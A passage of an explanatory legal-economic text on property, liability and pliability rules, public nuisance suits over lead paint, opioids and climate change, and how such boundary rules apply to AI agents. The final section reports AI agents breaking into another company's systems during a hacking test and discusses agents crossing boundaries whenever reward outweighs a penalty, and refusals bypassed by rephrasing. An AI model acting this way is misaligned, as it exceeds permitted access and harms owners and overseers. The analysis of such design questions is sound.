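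Self-stated prices seem more promising where an official taking is already likely. Under one proposal for compulsory purchase, the owner names a price and the government either pays it or leaves the land alone. If the government doesn't buy, the owner cannot sell during his lifetime for less than that price, adjusted for changes in local house prices, and his property tax is based on it. An owner who plans never to leave and pays little tax could still overstate the price.

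### Protection that changes on a trigger

An option fixes the form of protection from the start. Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky describe rules under which the form itself changes. A pliability rule, as Bell and Parchomovsky (2002), in *Pliability Rules*, define it, protects a right in one way while some condition holds and in another way once the condition changes. The name combines "property" and "liability". They distinguish several types, including these:

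| Type | How the protection changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | Property rule, then liability rule | After a takeover, the new owner forces out the remaining shareholders, who can ask a court to set the price |
| "Loperty" | Liability rule, then property rule | A polluter pays damages for some years and must then stop |
| Zero order | Property rule, then free use by everyone | A patent expires |
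| Title shifting | One person's property rule becomes another's | A squatter becomes the owner by adverse possession |
| Simultaneous | Property rule in general, liability rule for particular users | A statute lets mill owners flood nearby land if they pay |

Their main illustration is *Boomer*. The judges could have avoided sudden layoffs by letting the cement plant pay damages and continue for five years, then making the injunction absolute. If the harm was worth the $710,000 the company eventually paid, five years of dust would have cost it about $179,000 at 6 per cent interest. The company would also have had a strong reason to look for a technical solution, because it stood to lose the plant.

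The difficulty is the same one Judge Bergan saw in delaying the injunction. A judge might be reluctant to close the plant when the time ran out, and a company that expected the judge to let the plant stay open would do little research.

A court could tie the change in protection to an event, such as the invention of an affordable filter, instead of a date. An event suits the purpose better, but the company might then prefer not to find a filter. A good trigger is easy to verify and hard for either side to control, and a date is both.

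*Pliability Rules* recommends protection that changes over time where circumstances shift, where policies conflict, or where neither a property rule nor a liability rule works well alone. Protection has already changed in this way in several land disputes. In London, the council's resolution replaced the flat owners' property-rule protection against the remaining towers with a liability rule. In Germany, a neighbour who does not object to a careless encroachment is usually left with liability-rule protection as well. The Arizona feedlot's freedom to operate became a right to compensation once a town had grown up beside it.

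Rule (2021), in *Entitlement-Shifting Rules*, accepts the idea but thinks it covers too much. A squatter who succeeds in a claim of adverse possession takes the landowner's right without paying for it, so Rule would put adverse possession in a separate category. The distinction matters because taking away a right without payment needs a stronger justification than changing the remedy.

Rule adapts a test that Frank Michelman devised for government takings. The first question is whether the new holder values the right more than the old holder does. The next step is to compare the cost of arranging compensation with the demoralisation people feel when they see property taken without it. If the demoralisation is greater, the new holder should pay. Under this test, a squatter who claims land by adverse possession could keep it but have to buy it.

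### Do the designs work for land?

Critics object that option theorists draw general conclusions about property from examples that have little to do with it. Rose (1997), in *The Shadow of 'The Cathedral'*, thinks entitlement theorists claimed too much because they paid too little attention to their examples, and so blurred the differences between property, contract and accident law. Chang (2015), in *Optional Law in Property*, defends property rules for ordinary property when transaction costs are low. He also argues that calls use private information better than puts, and would drop the comparison with options altogether.

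In the two-person model, a put and a call held by the same person produce the same amount of dust. But if many people might want a piece of land, a call lets whoever wants it most buy it, while a put may force it on someone who has no use for it. Chang's preference for calls therefore makes more sense for land in general than for a dispute between two neighbours.

The broader objection is too sweeping, because legislatures have used calls in land law for a long time. Rule gives three examples:

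- Nineteenth-century mill acts let mill owners flood nearby land if they compensated its owners, sometimes for more than the damage.
- Modern statutes can require the separate owners of an oil or gas field to combine their operations, in return for compensation.
- In Iowa, a landowner with solar panels can acquire an easement over a neighbour's airspace to prevent shading, and must pay for it. Rule classifies this as rule four.

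Existing law also includes put options. For example, English owners who would lose part of a house or factory site to compulsory purchase can often make the authority buy the whole site. *Partial Takings* proposes an option-based remedy for owners in a similar position in the United States. Repeated taking and taking back has much less support in existing law, and the critics have a better case against it.

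A second objection is that people will use options strategically. If a factory has a put at $50,000, someone could open a barely profitable factory beside a house just to collect that sum for closing it. Rule four has a milder version of this problem, because the factory is paid only if the neighbour decides to stop it. A neighbour's put gives people a reason to move towards the dust, since a newcomer who would lose only $20,000 could demand $50,000. Courts could deny payment to anyone who moved there to be paid, but they would then have to decide why people had moved.

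Fixed prices can also go out of date. The German put sets the price of the strip at its value when the building crossed the line. If the strip was worth $2,000 then and is worth $1,200 now, the neighbour has a reason to sell. If it is now worth $6,000, he will keep it. The encroacher tends to become a buyer when the fixed price is above the strip's current value.

Complexity is a more serious problem for rights that many people must respect. Smith emphasises that under a simple rule to keep out, strangers need to know nothing more than the rule itself. With an option, a buyer, a tenant or a bank has to find out who holds it, what the price is and whether some trigger has already changed it. In the model, rule four was worth $2,500 more than rule two, an advantage that would disappear if 25 people each had to spend $100 on checking.

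How much people need to know about an option depends on how many of them it affects. A judgment that lets one neighbour stop one factory for $50,000 mainly concerns the two of them and whoever buys their land. An entry in the land register could warn those buyers. Everyone else must still stay off both properties. A plan to put every house and car up for sale at a price its owner sets would require strangers to look up prices all the time.

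## Handling harm spread over a whole population

An option or an injunction is fairly easy to design for one factory and one neighbour, but much harder when thousands of companies and millions of their customers contribute to a harm that nearly everyone suffers to some degree. Since the 1990s, American governments have tried to deal with such harms through public nuisance, the old wrong of blocking a highway or fouling a river. They have used it against makers of lead paint, sellers of opioid painkillers and producers of fossil fuels.

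### What a government has to prove

Public nuisance began in twelfth-century England as a way for the king to deal with people who encroached on royal property or blocked roads and waterways. Justice Winchester traces this history in the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The modern examples he quotes include a pond that breeds malarial mosquitoes and explosives stored in the middle of a city.

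The details vary by state, but a government normally has to prove that:

1. the public holds the right in question in common;
2. the defendant interfered with it unreasonably or unlawfully;
3. the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the interference; and
4. in many states, the defendant controlled whatever did the harm at the time.

Many judges hold that a public right is more than the sum of many private rights. Everyone in a town shares the water in its reservoir, so a company that poisons the reservoir violates a public right. If the company instead sells a harmful medicine to every household, these judges would say it has committed thousands of private wrongs.

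A private claimant must also show a special injury, traditionally one that differs in kind from what the public suffers. If a contractor leaves a crane across a road, a driver who arrives an hour late cannot sue, but a motorcyclist who hits the crane can. The rule protects the contractor from thousands of small claims over one obstruction. Oddly, it also means that the more people suffer in the same way, the fewer of them can sue, so redress for very large harms depends largely on whether a public official is willing to bring the case.

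### When everyone contributes

Judges usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. Suppose a town has a three-metre flood wall, and 100 companies' emissions each add half a centimetre to a flood, raising it from 2.8 metres to 3.3. If any one company had not emitted, the water would still have come over the wall, so each can truthfully say that it made no difference. Yet if none of them had emitted, the town would have stayed dry. A court can avoid this result by asking whether each company contributed substantially, but then it has to decide whether 1 per cent of the rise is substantial. The first German court to hear Lliuya's claim against RWE dismissed it largely because there were so many contributors.

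Even if a court accepts causation, it must decide how much each defendant owes. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy, and they could not tell which of some 200 companies had made the pills. California's highest court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. This method works best when the products are identical, and less well if one company's advertising increased everybody's sales.

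Control is a problem because the companies in these cases mostly sold products that other people then used. Unlike a factory, which can stop its own smoke, a drug company cannot recall a pill that a patient has already given to a friend.

An injunction may also do too little or too much. If a judge stops a company with 3 per cent of the market, its customers will buy from someone else. If the judge stops the whole industry, patients lose their pain relief and drivers lose their fuel. And if every victim could enforce the order, the industry would have to buy millions of consents to keep operating. Public nuisance helps with this last problem, because one public authority can settle for everyone it represents.

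### California's fund for lead paint

Companies had stopped selling lead paint for homes long before ten California cities and counties sued, so an injunction against selling it would have been useless. But the paint was still on the walls, and children were swallowing the dust and flakes. The cities and counties asked a judge to make the manufacturers pay for removing the hazard. Abatement means ending a nuisance or removing its effects, and an abatement fund is money set aside for that work.

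In 2014 the trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to put $1.15 billion into a fund. A state programme would use the money to inspect homes and make the paint safe. Anything left after four years would go back to the companies.

An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). It reasoned that the companies, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, which was worse than merely making it. But it limited the fund to homes built before 1951, because there was no evidence of later promotion. The trial judge then cut the sum to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

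The appeals court distinguished the fund from damages because the money would prevent future harm rather than compensate anyone for past harm. Suppose a city has 1,000 homes that would cost $10,000 each to make safe, and 50 children have already suffered harm worth $200,000 each. Either remedy would cost the companies $10 million, but the fund would pay only for work on the homes, while damages would go to the children. If the owners of 400 homes refused to let the workers in, $4 million of the fund would go back to the companies, whereas the children would not have to return any damages they hadn't spent.

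Most other courts had rejected similar claims. New Jersey's highest court did so in 2007 and Rhode Island's in 2008, and the Rhode Island judges held that a child's right not to be poisoned by lead is not a public right. An advantage of California's approach is that the work ends the hazard in each home. Its main weakness is that a company may have to pay for paint it did not make, because the three companies were jointly liable for the whole fund.

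### What $465 million was supposed to buy in Oklahoma

Oklahoma took abatement much further. In 2017 it sued three groups of drug manufacturers for misleading doctors about the risks of opioids. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, leaving Johnson & Johnson as the only defendant. After a 33-day trial without a jury, Judge Thad Balkman found that the company's marketing was a public nuisance and ordered it to fund one year of the state's abatement plan.

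He reached the figure by adding up the yearly cost of each programme. Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021) notes that the first total was $572 million, and that he reduced it because of a calculation error. He had added three zeros to a $107,683 item for standards on treating newborn babies. The corrected plan looked like this:

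| Programme | Cost | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment for opioid addiction | $232.9 million | 50% |
| Pain prevention and pain treatment without opioids | $103.3 million | 22% |
| Screening patients for drug problems and referring them to treatment | $56.9 million | 12% |
| Supplementary addiction services | $31.8 million | 7% |
| Care for babies born with withdrawal symptoms | $20.6 million | 4% |
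| Extra staff for regulators, investigators and the attorney general | $11.1 million | 2% |
| Other items, including $1.6 million for overdose medicine and training | $8.4 million | 2% |

The state wanted the company to pay about $9.3 billion to cover twenty years. Balkman allowed only one year because he thought the state had not proved what the later years would cost.

The award did not depend on how many opioids Johnson & Johnson had sold. The company accounted for 3 per cent of the state's opioid prescriptions, and 3 per cent of the plan's cost would have been about $14 million. Balkman also did not deduct the other companies' settlements, which would have reduced the award to $110 million if all of that money had gone towards the same year.

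The state reasonably replied that Johnson & Johnson had promoted the general idea that doctors were undertreating pain, which would also have helped its competitors. If so, the company's 3 per cent market share understates its contribution, but it is hard to see how that could justify charging it for everything.

In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to one. Winchester gave three main reasons: selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, the company did not control its drugs after selling them, and the state's theory could make a manufacturer liable forever for products it had sold decades earlier. He also thought the plan was not really abatement, because the company had stopped promoting opioids several years before and people would still be addicted after it paid.

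This last objection is only partly convincing. Treating an addicted person can end the harmful condition in that person, much as stripping a wall ends it in a house. But salaries for the attorney general's staff look more like ordinary public spending, and a judge who reviews a plan line by line is doing something close to budgeting.

Justice Edmondson was the only dissenter. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021), he thought the state's nuisance statute covered the company's conduct and the majority had read it too narrowly. The statute refers broadly to endangering the "health, or safety of others", which gives his reading some support.

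### Pharmacies and distributors

Two Ohio counties, Lake and Trumbull, won a jury verdict against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for filling opioid prescriptions without proper controls. A federal judge then awarded them about $650 million for abatement. The pharmacies appealed, and the federal appeals court asked Ohio's highest court whether state law allowed the claim.

Ohio's judges allowed a public nuisance suit against gun manufacturers in 2002. The legislature responded by amending its product-liability statute, which now abolishes common-law public nuisance claims over the sale of a product. In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, counties argued that the statute covered only claims for compensatory damages, whereas they wanted abatement. Deters (2024) held that the kind of remedy made no difference. Legal Newsline's *After $80B in settlements, Ohio's top court just rejected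 the central premise* is blunter and treats the abatement award as damages under another name.

The West Virginia case tested the rule on control. The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County sued the three largest drug distributors, alleging that their opioid shipments to local pharmacies exceeded any legitimate demand. In 2022 Judge Faber ruled for the distributors, holding among other things that the state's public nuisance law did not cover the distribution of opioids. JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) reports that the federal appeals court disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back, with a proposed $2.5 billion abatement plan at stake.

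The governments lost again on 18 November 2026. Varona (2026), in *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*, explains that Faber found no proof that anyone had diverted the drugs to illegal use while the distributors controlled them. That standard is very hard to meet against a distributor, because most diversion happens after a pharmacy has the pills. The governments had complained that the distributors kept sending more pills.

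Baltimore went to trial on its own and won $266 million from opioid distributors. The trial judge cut the award to about $52 million, and the city later lost that as well. *Maryland Court Overturns $266M Baltimore Opioid Ruling* (Airiel B., 2026) reports that the state's highest court refused to make the companies broadly liable for the misuse of legally prescribed drugs. Baltimore still did well overall, because it had settled with other companies for more than $400 million before the trial.

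### Why the companies paid anyway

Governments collected far more by settling than in court. The national total was nearly $60 billion according to a lawyer for the Ohio counties, cited in the ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*, and $80 billion according to a Legal Newsline headline. The largest agreement, which took effect in 2022, was worth up to $26 billion. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion of that, and the three distributors sued by Huntington agreed to pay the rest over 18 years. A later plan for Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, was worth up to $7.4 billion.

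Although several courts rejected the legal theory, companies paid large sums because their possible losses were enormous. Oklahoma asked for $9.3 billion, or roughly $2,300 for each resident. If every state had won as much per head, the industry would have owed about $770 billion. Avoiding even a 5 per cent chance of that result would have been worth about $38 billion. Companies also had to consider the cost of defending thousands of suits.

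Most of the opioid money therefore came from bargaining over a doubtful right. The bargaining was difficult because a company that settled with a state could still be sued by that state's cities and counties. To discourage such holdouts, the $26 billion agreement paid a state more if its local governments joined. It also required the states to spend at least 85 per cent of the money on the opioid problem, partly because many states had spent most of their payments from the 1998 tobacco settlement on things unrelated to tobacco.

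The settlements also changed the companies' behaviour. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids for ten years, and the distributors agreed to share data on suspicious orders. A court could have ordered a distributor to monitor its shipments without deciding how much addiction treatment the distributor should fund. Such an order would have fitted the traditional idea of abatement much better than an order to fund treatment.

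### Climate claims under federal law

The first important American climate cases relied on federal common law, the rules that federal judges make. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), a group of states, New York City and several land trusts sued five power companies that together produced about 10 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. They wanted a judge to cap these emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

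The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and this displaced judge-made rules, even though the agency had not yet set limits for existing power plants. Justice Ginsburg thought an expert agency was better equipped than individual judges to balance the environmental benefit of a limit against the country's need for energy.

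Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, asked for money instead of a cap on emissions. Sea ice no longer protected its barrier island from winter storms, and moving the village could cost as much as $400 million. In 2012 a federal appeals court dismissed its suit against ExxonMobil and other energy companies. The court held that if Congress had displaced the right to sue, it had displaced every remedy, including damages. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2013.

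To an economist, the two cases were less alike than the appeals court suggested, because a cap requires the judge to decide how much a company should emit, while damages leave that decision to the company. The village would still have had trouble proving causation, and a judge would have had to decide whether the emissions were unreasonable.

### Honolulu, Boulder and the Supreme Court

Neither decision settled whether governments could sue under state law. According to the National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*, nearly 60 state and local governments have sued energy companies since 2017. The highest courts of Hawaii and Colorado have let such claims proceed, but Maryland's highest court and a federal appeals court in New York have held that federal law bars them.

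Honolulu's case has gone furthest of the suits that survived. Hawaii's highest court allowed it to proceed in 2023, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2025. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate* reports that by March 2026 the trial judge had also refused to rule for the companies without a trial.

The city and county of Boulder sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018 for public nuisance, private nuisance and trespass, among other wrongs. They want money for the local costs of heat, wildfires and other damage. The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026 but had not ruled by 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) described the decision as forthcoming. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block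 major climate-change lawsuit* reports that a ruling is expected by summer 2027.

The main question is whether federal law prevents Colorado from applying its own tort law to a harm with sources all over the world. The companies argue that earlier decisions on interstate pollution limit a state's power to judge pollution that harms it but comes from elsewhere. Boulder replies that it is suing over production and misleading marketing, and is not trying to regulate emissions.

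The Court could also leave the question undecided. The justices asked both sides whether it has jurisdiction, since the Colorado case has not yet reached trial. Justice Alito is not taking part, so a four-to-four tie is possible and would leave the Colorado decision in place. After a dismissal or a tie, Boulder could continue its suit, but courts elsewhere would still disagree about the law.

Some, but not all, of the other cases are on hold until the decision. On 24 November 2026, a Washington State appeals commissioner refused to let energy companies appeal early in a suit by two Native American tribes, according to *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (Adlin, 2026).

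### A claim by one man in New Zealand

In *Smith v Fonterra* (2024), a private claimant sued seven companies linked to about a third of New Zealand's reported emissions. Mike Smith, a Māori elder with interests in coastal land, asked for orders requiring them to cut their net emissions to zero over time. The Court of Appeal had dismissed his claim, partly because everyone in the world is both a cause and a victim of climate change, though to very different degrees.

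New Zealand's Supreme Court unanimously reinstated Smith's claim. It noted that nineteenth-century judges had also dealt with rivers fouled by many polluters, and it thought a court should hear the evidence before deciding how far the old principles extend. It also thought Smith had at least an arguable case that he had suffered the special injury a private claimant needs, given the threat to his own land and customary interests. The court did not decide whether any of the companies was liable.

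The case of a river polluted by twenty mills is a useful precedent for holding several contributors liable together, but a weaker one for the remedy Smith wanted. Stopping all twenty mills would clean the river, but the climate would hardly change if seven New Zealand companies stopped emitting altogether.

### Regulation by lawsuit?

Critics first object that nobody can tell what public nuisance forbids. Beck (2022), in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, quotes a well-known complaint that lawyers have applied the word "nuisance" to everything "from an alarming advertisement to a cockroach baked in a pie". Winchester asked whether sugar producers would be liable for obesity. The worry is reasonable, although a company that knowingly misleads its customers has less reason to be surprised by liability than one that only sells sugar.

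Defenders can point out that governments used the tort against large industries long before modern regulation. The neighbouring state of Georgia also sued the copper smelters that Tennessee judges declined to stop in 1904, because the fumes were killing its forests and crops. In 1907, when no federal agency regulated air pollution, the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction. But Georgia was suing two known companies, which could control their own furnaces.

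A more serious criticism is that judges are raising and spending money without a legislature. This is persuasive against Oklahoma's plan, under which one judge assigned a company's money to 21 government programmes. For similar reasons, Judge Bergan refused in *Boomer* to make general pollution policy.

Critics also call the climate suits a de facto carbon tax, which is less accurate. A tax of $50 on each ton emitted gives a company a reason to emit less. But a company owes the same damages for oil it sold in 1990 however much it sells now, so the damages affect its behaviour only if it expects more suits. Boulder's lawyer told the justices that, under the deception claim, the companies could keep producing as much fuel as properly informed customers wanted.

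The companies' lawyer warned that 90,000 municipalities could bring similar suits. That many suits would not necessarily lead to excessive payments. If ten cities each lose $100 million and a company is responsible for 2 per cent of each loss, it should pay each city $2 million, or $20 million in total. But payments could become excessive if courts use different methods. If courts in five of the cities made the company pay the whole loss, as Balkman did with Johnson & Johnson, it would owe $510 million in total. A single national rule would avoid this, which is probably the best argument for leaving the matter to Congress.

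But Congress may do nothing. Defenders see the suits as a way to deal with a harm that regulators have left alone, and add that a legislature can always overrule the judges, as Ohio's did. According to Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority*, some commentators also think the federal government weakened the companies' position by withdrawing the finding behind its greenhouse-gas rules for vehicles. New York's legislature passed a law to charge large producers for climate costs, but two federal district courts struck it down. So the companies object both to judges acting without a legislature and to a single state dealing with the problem, whether through its courts or its legislature.

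### Which of the four rules?

The cap the states wanted in *American Electric Power* was closest to rule one, because the companies would have had to stay below it whatever they offered to pay. Boulder is asking for rule two, under which the companies pay for the harm and keep operating. Where courts reject public nuisance altogether, as in Oklahoma and Ohio, rule three applies to that claim, although individual victims may still have other claims against the companies.

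Abatement funds are harder to classify. California's was closer to rule one, because the money was meant to give the public homes without a lead hazard. The order therefore worked like an injunction to clean up, with the state doing the work at the companies' expense. Oklahoma's award was closer to rule two, because it would have let the industry go on selling opioids while a court decided the cost of treating the damage.

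Rule four has come from legislatures, as Calabresi and Melamed expected. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal-fired power and agreed to pay the operators of its lignite plants €4.35 billion of taxpayers' money in compensation, including €2.6 billion for RWE.

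## Setting boundary rules for AI systems

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, such as booking a flight or fixing code. The boundaries it meets include passwords, private files and other companies' servers, and its designer has to decide in advance what it should do at each one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July during a test of their hacking ability.

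A designer can choose among three rules for a given boundary:

- Never cross. The agent stays out whatever it would gain and whoever agrees.
- Cross only with consent. The owner can lift the barrier, for money or for nothing.
- Cross if the benefit exceeds a stated cost. This is a priced permission, and the owner has no say.

Absolute bans, consent rules and compensation rules correspond roughly to inalienability rules, property rules and liability rules. An ordinary injunction falls under the consent rule, so a designer who copied its wording into an agent as an absolute ban would make the agent stricter than the law.

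### Penalties, budgets and bans

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which they score the results of an agent's actions and adjust the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If they subtract 60 points for each crossing, the penalty works like compensation, because the agent learns to cross whenever that adds more than 60 points to the rest of its score.

Instead of a price, the designer can set a limit. In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its expected reward *R* while keeping its expected cost *C* at or below a limit *d*. If each crossing costs 1, then *d* is the average number of crossings the designer will accept. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two quantities in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

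*L* = *R* − λ(*C* − *d*)

Training raises λ, which acts as a penalty per crossing, when the agent crosses more often than allowed, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the agent is under the limit. The designer chooses the allowed number of crossings, and training adjusts the penalty to fit. With a fixed penalty, the number of crossings depends on the penalty the designer chose.

Suppose an agent has 100 chances to cross each month, and the gains from crossing are spread evenly between 0 and 200. It crosses 70 times if the penalty is 60 per crossing, but only 5 times if it has a limit of 5, in which case λ settles at about 190. If all the gains doubled, it would cross 85 times under the penalty. Under the limit it would still cross 5 times, and λ would rise to about 380.

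So the limit allows some crossings, and the agent makes them where they bring the most reward. The limit also applies only to the average. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 crossings in a month has an expected total of 5 crossings and satisfies the limit, although few designers would accept it. Setting *d* to zero would rule out that plan, but it would also rule out every other action with any chance of a crossing.

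A ban removes the crossing from the actions the agent can choose, so the agent cannot cross however large the reward. Withholding a password does this fairly well. Training an agent to refuse is weaker, because it makes the crossing unlikely but still possible. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that agents built on language models can behave differently when someone rephrases an instruction.

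Under a consent rule, an AI agent may cross a boundary only after the owner agrees. The agent can choose to ask, but it should have no control over the answer. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates the actions an agent controls from those of its environment. In these terms, a consent rule protects the owner only as long as his reply is an action of the environment.

### What a wrong price costs

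Suppose an agent could finish a job sooner by using another company's server without permission. The gain is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. The designer estimates the harm to the server's owner at $60 and sets the penalty at that amount, but the true harm is $150. The agent will use the server whenever the gain is above $60, so the harm exceeds the gain whenever the gain is between $60 and $150.

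Under the consent rule, asking costs $5. The agent still uses the wrong estimate, so it asks whenever the gain is above $65. The owner replies that he wants $150, and the agent pays only if the gain exceeds that.

| Rule | When the agent crosses | Average value per opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never cross | Never | $0 |
| Price of $60 | Gain above $60 | −$14.00 |
| Price of $150 | Gain above $150 | $6.25 |
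| Consent, with $5 to ask | Gain above $150 | $2.88 |

Requiring the owner's consent produces less than charging the correct price, because the agent wastes money on requests that the owner refuses. But the designer can set the correct price only if they already know the harm, while under the consent rule the owner supplies that knowledge.

Setting the price too low is worse than setting it too high. In this example, any price between $100 and $200 does better than a ban, and a price above $200 has the same effect as a ban. A price below $100 does worse than a ban, and a price of zero loses $50 on average. A designer who is unsure of the harm should therefore set the price high, much as courts add an extra penalty when someone deliberately takes what he could have bought.

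The comparison changes when many people own what the agent wants to use. Suppose a network test worth $40,000 would slow down 10,000 home routers and cost each owner $1. The test should go ahead, because its benefit is four times the total harm. But asking all the owners for consent, at $5 each, would cost $50,000, so the consent rule would in effect ban the test. A rule that set a price instead would allow it, even if the designer had overestimated the harm at $3 per owner.

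The agent could spend $500 asking 100 owners and use their answers to estimate the average harm. This would make the price more accurate, but the other 9,900 owners would still not have agreed to anything.

### Boundaries as a place to walk away to

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues for treating boundaries as basic. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a digital firewall or a national border. Critch distinguishes such a layer from an arbitrary constraint, although social norms can help to maintain it. In one of his examples, a man who would like to hug his boss is expected to ask permission before crossing the boundary.

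Critch's main argument comes from bargaining theory. The standard formulas for dividing the gains from a deal depend on what each side will get if the talks fail. Critch points out that this fallback is not fixed in real life, because each side may be able to make the other's worse. A fallback is meaningful only if people have a protected place to walk away to, and for many people that place is their home.

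In the server example, suppose the agent would gain $200 from using the server and the owner would lose $150. If the agent must stay out unless they make a deal, a deal creates $50 of value, and splitting that equally means the owner receives $175. If the agent can use the server without paying, the owner has nothing to withhold and can expect no payment. A right to refuse is therefore valuable even to an owner who intends to sell access.

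Critch's account is most convincing for skin and firewalls, where there is a definite layer to cross, and gives less guidance on noise or dust. Critch explains why boundaries matter, but not when the benefit of crossing one would justify doing so.

### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They want the law to place duties directly on agents, and want developers to give agents "a strong motivation to obey the law". An agent that merely compared its gain with the likely damages would be treating damages as the price of breaking the law. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar but briefer proposal for legal frameworks that set basic constraints on agents in the spirit of existing law.

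O'Keefe and colleagues argue that today's AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, whereas earlier legal scholars assumed that someone would have to translate each law or injunction into computer code. They worry most about government, where officials and the state are often immune from being sued, so the threat of damages does little. An AI agent that obeyed every order there could be more dangerous than a human employee who might refuse.

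"Follow the law" does not settle which of the three rules an agent should use, because the law uses all of them. An agent planning Steenberg's delivery would have had to take the snowy road. An agent running the cement plant in *Boomer* could have kept the dust falling once the company had paid. Before any judgment, that agent would have had to predict whether a court would find the dust unreasonable, and lawyers often disagree about that. The proposal is clearer for the laws it stresses most, which are core parts of constitutional and criminal law, because few of them let a violator pay and continue.

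### Agreements that nobody made

Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to AI systems that can't stop to negotiate with everyone. An agent could hold real negotiations, simulate them, or apply a simple rule that summarises past agreements. The paper proposes that the agent choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the resources that method uses.

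Simulation usually takes more computing than a rule but works better in unusual cases. For example, suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m. If every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the reason for the ban no longer applies, and an agent that understood this could allow an exception.

They measure mutual benefit by multiplying everyone's gains together. If one person gains nothing, the product is zero however much everyone else gains, so this protects individuals better than a price does. But they measure each gain from a starting point without cooperation, and Critch's argument applies to that starting point. If the agent could use the server for free at that starting point, an offer of $10 would count as a benefit to the owner.

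The party is an easy case because the neighbours actually agreed, whereas a simulated agreement is only a prediction. A simulated negotiation between Steenberg and the Jacques, assuming both sides were reasonable, would probably have ended in a modest fee for crossing a snowy field, but Mr Jacque had said that it was not a question of money. English judges also imagine negotiations, but they do it to set a payment after refusing an injunction. It is much more doubtful for an agent to use the same method to decide whether it may cross.

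### Fixed limits with judgement for the rest

AI companies' published rules combine fixed limits with more flexible guidance. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, and relies on judgement for most other decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec separates rules that no user or business customer can override from defaults they can change.

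Anthropic's absolute limits restrict only what the model itself does, so it can always comply with all of them by refusing. They don't require it to prevent other people from making weapons of mass destruction, for example. A ban on outcomes, by contrast, can be impossible to obey. A self-driving car can't guarantee that nobody will ever hit it, even though it can always avoid steering into another car.

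The mixture seems sensible. An absolute limit suits a harm so large that no plausible benefit would justify it. The agent then has nothing to weigh, and a persuasive argument for an exception is more likely to be a trick than to be sound. Crossing most boundaries does less harm, and the amount varies. Opening a private file, for example, might expose a list of passwords or only an old lunch menu.

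### From Hank's neighbour to the protected file

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models can tell when a boundary rule should have an exception. It used stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property without permission. The acts ranged from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. In some versions, the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son if he refused.

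In an earlier psychology study that asked people the same questions, only 3 per cent thought Hank could break all his neighbour's windows for $100, but 87 per cent thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son. Most people approved of the act in 11 of the 54 property cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched the majority in the other 43.

None of the models of that time clearly beat a program that always answers "no" on the property cases. That program scored 70.6 on a standard combined measure of accuracy. GPT-3 scored 72.6, with a margin of error of about 6, and a version of InstructGPT that reasoned through the purpose of the rule and the harm scored 70.7.

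InstructGPT was also bad at estimating how much compensation people would require for damage to their property. Jin and colleagues compared its estimates with answers from the earlier study, which had asked 100 people how much someone would have to be paid to allow each kind of damage. On a logarithmic scale, the model's average error was about two and a half times its error for a general set of actions. An agent built on it would have been a poor candidate for priced permission.

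Levine and colleagues later ran similar tests on four newer models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They added 240 cases about AI agents, such as an agent deciding whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it can't reach the collaborator who owns the file. In half of the cases, crossing the boundary did serious harm for a small benefit to one party, while in the other half it did little harm and benefited everyone, including the owner.

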